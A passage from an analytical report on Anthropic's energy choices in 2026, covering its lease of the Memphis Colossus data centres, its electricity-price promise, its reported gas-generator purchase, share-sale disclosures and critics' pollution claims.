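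Anthropic had a similar opportunity when it enlarged the contract. In May it badly needed chips, and SpaceX could have found other uses for them. By October SpaceX depended on Anthropic for a third of its revenue, and Anthropic was offering to more than double its monthly payments. Neither company has said that Anthropic asked for cleaner power in return.

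## Whether the deal fits Anthropic's energy promises

Renting the Memphis data centres didn't break any of Anthropic's published energy promises, because the only detailed ones concern what other people pay for electricity. The company doesn't appear to have set any target for its greenhouse gas emissions or air pollution. In September 2026 it reportedly also bought gas generators of its own.

### The promise on electricity prices

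SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Anthropic's main energy promise on 11 February, three months before the SpaceX deal. Data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills in two ways. A utility may have to build power lines and substations to connect them, and it usually spreads the cost among all its customers. The extra demand can also push up the price of electricity.

Anthropic promised in *Covering electricity price increases* to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. It also said it would work to bring new power generation online to match their consumption. Until that generation is running, Anthropic would estimate how much its demand raises prices, with help from utilities and outside experts, and cover the increase. Fast Company's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* (2026) called the plan short on details. That is fair, since one customer's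 effect on a market price is hard to isolate and the announcement gave no method.

These commitments apply directly to data centres that partners develop for Anthropic's own use. For capacity leased in existing data centres, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways to address our own workloads' effects on prices". Colossus 1 already existed when Anthropic leased it, so only this weaker statement applies to Memphis customers. Colossus 2 is harder to classify because SpaceX was still adding chips there after Anthropic signed, but neither company has described it as a joint development.

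When Anthropic announced the SpaceX deal in May, it repeated the promise for "our data centers in the US" and left out the exception for leased capacity. Anyone who read only that announcement could easily have thought the promise covered Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Policy*, a statement of its positions on its website, uses the narrower phrase "our own data centers".

Extending the full promise to Memphis wouldn't have helped the people who breathe the exhaust. Colossus 2 had no grid connection in May, so it had almost no direct effect on electricity bills, but its turbines cause most of the local air pollution. The promise makes on-site gas a little more attractive to Anthropic, because a data centre with its own generators needs fewer grid upgrades and doesn't compete for grid power, which leaves Anthropic less to reimburse. The new generation that Anthropic promised to bring online doesn't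 have to be clean, so a gas plant would count. The promise also doesn't cover heating bills, although on-site generators compete with households for gas and pipeline space.

In February, Anthropic came closest to an environmental commitment when it said that being a "responsible neighbor" includes addressing environmental impacts. Its only example was cooling that uses less water, and it gave no figures.

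Its statement about broadening its energy mix is just as open-ended, with no amount, date or place. Better Data Center Project found renewable commitments only in Norway, connected to a data centre lease from Bitdeer, and in Canada, connected to a campus that the developer EverWind plans in Nova Scotia. Norway already gets nearly all its electricity from dams and wind farms, so a data centre there would have had fairly clean power anyway. Nearly all the capacity in the group's study of Anthropic is in the United States, where the group found no such commitment.

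### What Anthropic asked for in 2025

Joshi cites a paper Anthropic published in July 2025, *Build AI in America*, as evidence that the company wanted more gas. He writes that Anthropic urged the government to set a target for a "minimum amount" of new gas generation. This is a misreading, because the "notional targets for natural gas projects" in the paper's appendix are dates. Anthropic suggested that the government lease federal land for gas projects by the end of 2025 and finish environmental reviews and air permits by late 2026, so that builders could complete the plants by late 2028. It didn't propose a number of plants or megawatts.

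The same appendix has similar timetables for solar, geothermal, power lines and data centres. The solar timetable is quicker, with construction finished by January 2028. Nuclear power has no timetable, because Anthropic thought new reactors would come too late to meet the demand it expected by 2028. Anthropic did ask for faster nuclear licensing and more government loans.

The paper did suggest one possible target for the government: 1 GW of new "baseload" power, from plants that can run around the clock, in every western state by 2026. Gas plants could meet that target, but so could geothermal plants, which Anthropic discussed at much greater length. Anthropic also wrote that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical choices for training AI models over the next few years.

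Joshi is still right that Anthropic wanted more gas plants, since the company asked for faster permits for them. It argued that developers should be free to choose their own power sources, because ruling some out could make American AI less competitive. It also proposed a federal stockpile of turbines and other scarce equipment.

Joshi doesn't mention a passage that is more relevant to Memphis, in which Anthropic suggested that the EPA explore letting states add national security exemptions to New Source Review. This is the Clean Air Act's main permit system for building new sources of pollution, and the NAACP says xAI needed one of its permits in Southaven. A year after the paper, the Justice Department was defending xAI's turbines on national security grounds.

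Anthropic only asked the government to change a rule, which is different from building without a permit. It also suggested that the EPA help states update their rules to meet air quality standards sooner. But the company evidently saw air permits as a possible source of delay well before it rented a data centre whose owner had started operating it without them.

Southaven would also have done badly on the criteria Anthropic proposed for choosing sites on federal land, which included good air quality and minimal harm to surrounding communities. Southaven already had a smog problem, and there are homes close to the turbines.

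### Buying gas generators

In late September 2026 Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators. The seller, OnePWR Solutions of San Antonio, had ordered them from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. According to Stan, who relayed the Financial Times' report, Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR. It instead took over the orders and the job of installing the generators.

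The reported size of the deal comes from one unnamed person. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) adds that an adviser on the transaction didn't identify the buyer. Anthropic hasn't denied the report, which fits what it has told investors about its plans. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) described the purchase as the largest of its kind by an AI company.

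The generators have nearly as much capacity as all the temporary turbines that regulators counted in Southaven in July. If they turn 40% of the gas's heat into electricity and run at full power all year, they would emit about 6.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is an upper limit, and some of the generators may be spares. Nobody outside the companies seems to know where Anthropic will put them.

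The generators' price is only slightly more than the monthly fee that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX from December, but buying equipment on this scale is unusual for the company. Anthropic normally pays to use buildings and chips that other companies own. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, a seventh of the generators' price. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

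Owning the generators makes Anthropic more directly responsible for their emissions. In Memphis, it can say that SpaceX chose the turbines and their pollution controls, but it couldn't say that about machines it had bought and installed itself. If it also operates them, the emissions from the gas they burn will count in its carbon accounts as its own direct emissions (Scope 1), not as a supplier's.

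### What the share-sale filing says about gas

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October confirms that the company plans to use on-site gas, whatever the details of the generator deal. The statement appears in a risk section titled "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints", according to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026). Some of the planned data centres will have dedicated gas plants on site, and Anthropic's main worry is whether pipelines will have room to deliver the fuel. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic disclosed in the amended version of 2 November that it will pay for the fuel at some of these sites, so higher gas prices would directly raise its costs.

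These are warnings to investors, and a company must disclose any serious risk to its business. They are useful evidence because Anthropic had no reason to exaggerate its dependence on gas just before selling shares. The risks are also real. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reported that data centre developers were damaging turbines because they lacked experience running power plants.

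### Disclosure compared with Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta, unlike Anthropic, publish their emissions and have net-zero goals, meaning that they aim to cut emissions and remove enough carbon dioxide from the air to cancel out the rest. But they are also building gas-powered data centres, as a list of recent deals compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) shows.

| Company | Emissions from electricity in its latest figures | Net-zero goal | Examples of on-site power deals |
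|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 million tonnes | Yes | 930 MW of off-grid turbines; a Wyoming site with over 1 GW of turbines and 900 MW of fuel cells |
| Microsoft | 12 million tonnes | Yes | Over 5 GW signed in 2026, including 2.7 GW with Chevron |
| Meta | 5.9 million tonnes | Yes | 300–500 MW from Enchanted Rock |
| Anthropic | Not published | None | 300–500 MW from Enchanted Rock; 1.7 GW of generators from OnePWR |

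The emissions figures are totals before any credit for renewable energy purchases. Google's and Microsoft's are well above their 2024 levels, so neither company's goal has yet stopped its emissions from growing. Outsiders can see this growth because both companies disclose their emissions. For Anthropic, they have to identify the data centres it uses and estimate each one's energy use, as Better Data Center Project did to reach its middle estimate of 32 million tonnes for 2028.

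Customers also lack data on the climate impact of AI models. Sasha Luccioni, whose Sustainable AI Group assesses that impact, told Raimonde and Maxwell that many companies want to choose cleaner AI but are "flying blind". Developers such as Anthropic don't publish the necessary data, so her group has to use openly available models as stand-ins.

Anthropic has hired a former Salesforce employee to help build up its sustainability reporting and advertised for a director of infrastructure and energy accounting. Parts of this work are difficult, since there is no agreed way to allocate the emissions from training a model, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic publishes no total for the electricity it uses. OpenAI, which is also preparing to sell shares, hadn't published its emissions by August either.

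American investors no longer push companies hard on environmental issues. Funds with an environmental or social focus attracted about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025, according to Raimonde and Maxwell. They also note that neither the criticism of Colossus nor SpaceX's minimal environmental disclosures seemed to hurt its share sale in June. Anthropic had good reason to expect the same for its own share sale in November.

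### Criticism around the share sale

Anthropic's sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion on 18 November. Eight days earlier, Hong had reported an expected value of $1.3 trillion, so the criticism in between did not visibly lower the price.

Greenpeace's "climate furnace" remark was the harshest criticism. Yoder, in the environmental news site Grist, contrasted Anthropic's near-silence on climate change with its concern about catastrophic AI. Worland, in TIME, contrasted that near-silence with the company's reliance on gas for its coming data centres. Both are largely right that Anthropic has said little about climate change. The criticism of its gas use would apply equally to Microsoft, though Microsoft at least reports its emissions.

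The campaign group Climate Power also attacked Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, arguing that there is "no 'public benefit'" in asking communities to accept more air pollution for computing power. Anthropic's legal duty to weigh the interests of people its conduct affects should cover those who live beside the data centres' power plants. But the public benefit named in its charter is responsible AI, not a clean environment. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so the neighbours can't enforce the duty.

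Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Greenpeace or Climate Power.

### Whether Anthropic pollutes more than Musk's companies

Climate Power said on 9 November that Anthropic "now has a bigger air pollution footprint" than xAI and SpaceX, based on the group's own Data Center Air Pollution Tracker. In its statement, the group didn't define "footprint", list the pollutants or explain whether the ranking includes power plants that don't exist yet.

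The ranking probably includes at least some planned plants, though the statement doesn't settle it. Climate Power's president, Lori Lodes, said that Anthropic was one of the cleaner companies when the tracking began. A company can fall that far quickly much more easily if the tracker adds planned sites as the company signs contracts for them than if it counts only sites already running. But Lodes also said the new generators would make Anthropic's pollution "even worse", which suggests that the ranking doesn't count those generators.

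The claim could still be true of pollution today if the tracker counts power plants on the public grid. American grid electricity causes roughly 0.3 to 0.5 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, or about 1,300 to 2,200 tons a year for 1 GW of constant use. Qiang and colleagues' inventory implies that the temporary turbines in Southaven emit about 2,100 tons a year, as much as 1 to 1.6 GW of grid electricity would cause. Anthropic may well use that much outside Memphis, since it expected nearly 1 GW from Amazon alone by the end of 2026.

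If Gauld and colleagues' satellite estimate of 8,400 tons is right instead, Anthropic would have to use around 4 to 6.5 GW of grid power to match Southaven's emissions, which is very unlikely in 2026. The ranking could therefore depend on which estimate of those emissions Climate Power used. It also depends on who is blamed for Memphis, and Climate Power apparently blames Musk.

Even if Climate Power is right about the totals, people near Anthropic's other data centres aren't necessarily worse off than people in Southaven. Grid power plants are scattered, and many have tall chimneys that spread the exhaust over a wide area. Southaven has dozens of turbines in one place near homes. Climate Power calls Anthropic a "worse-polluting" company than Musk's in the title of its statement. That is reasonable as a forecast based on Anthropic's contracts, but the statement doesn't give the figures needed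 to support it as a description of Anthropic's pollution in November 2026.

### An emergency measure or a settled preference

Anthropic's defenders could say that Colossus was an emergency measure. Demand for Claude had far exceeded the company's plans, so Anthropic used a data centre that was ready. The contract was short and expensive, and Anthropic has said it wants to replace short-term capacity. The 2025 paper partly supports this reading. In it, Anthropic expected the largest data centres to need grid connections, and treated on-site power partly as a way for them to open at reduced capacity while they waited to be connected. Leaving aside the permits, xAI did roughly that at Colossus 1.

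But this reading doesn't fit what Anthropic did next. By September it had known about the shortage for months and had heard the objections to Memphis, yet it then enlarged the SpaceX contract and bought gas generators. It is planning data centres with their own gas plants and has agreed to pay for the fuel. Global Data Center Hub also reports that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. These agreements may not all be for gas, but 20 years is too long for an emergency measure.

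The evidence suggests that Anthropic consistently prioritises speed, more than that it prefers gas. Anthropic has disclosed renewable commitments in Norway and Canada, and about three-quarters of the American capacity that Better Data Center Project studied will use the grid. The generators were attractive partly because OnePWR had ordered them two years earlier, so Anthropic could skip much of the wait for new ones. Anthropic seems happy to use clean power when it is the fastest available, but in the United States the fastest option has often been gas, and Anthropic has made no promise that would lead it to wait for something cleaner.

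Colossus may still turn out to be an exception in running generators without air permits, as there is no report that Anthropic plans to do the same with its own. Permanent gas plants of this size normally need such permits, and the applications are usually public and state how much pollution the equipment could release. The first official figures for air pollution from Anthropic's own power plants may therefore come from a state regulator.
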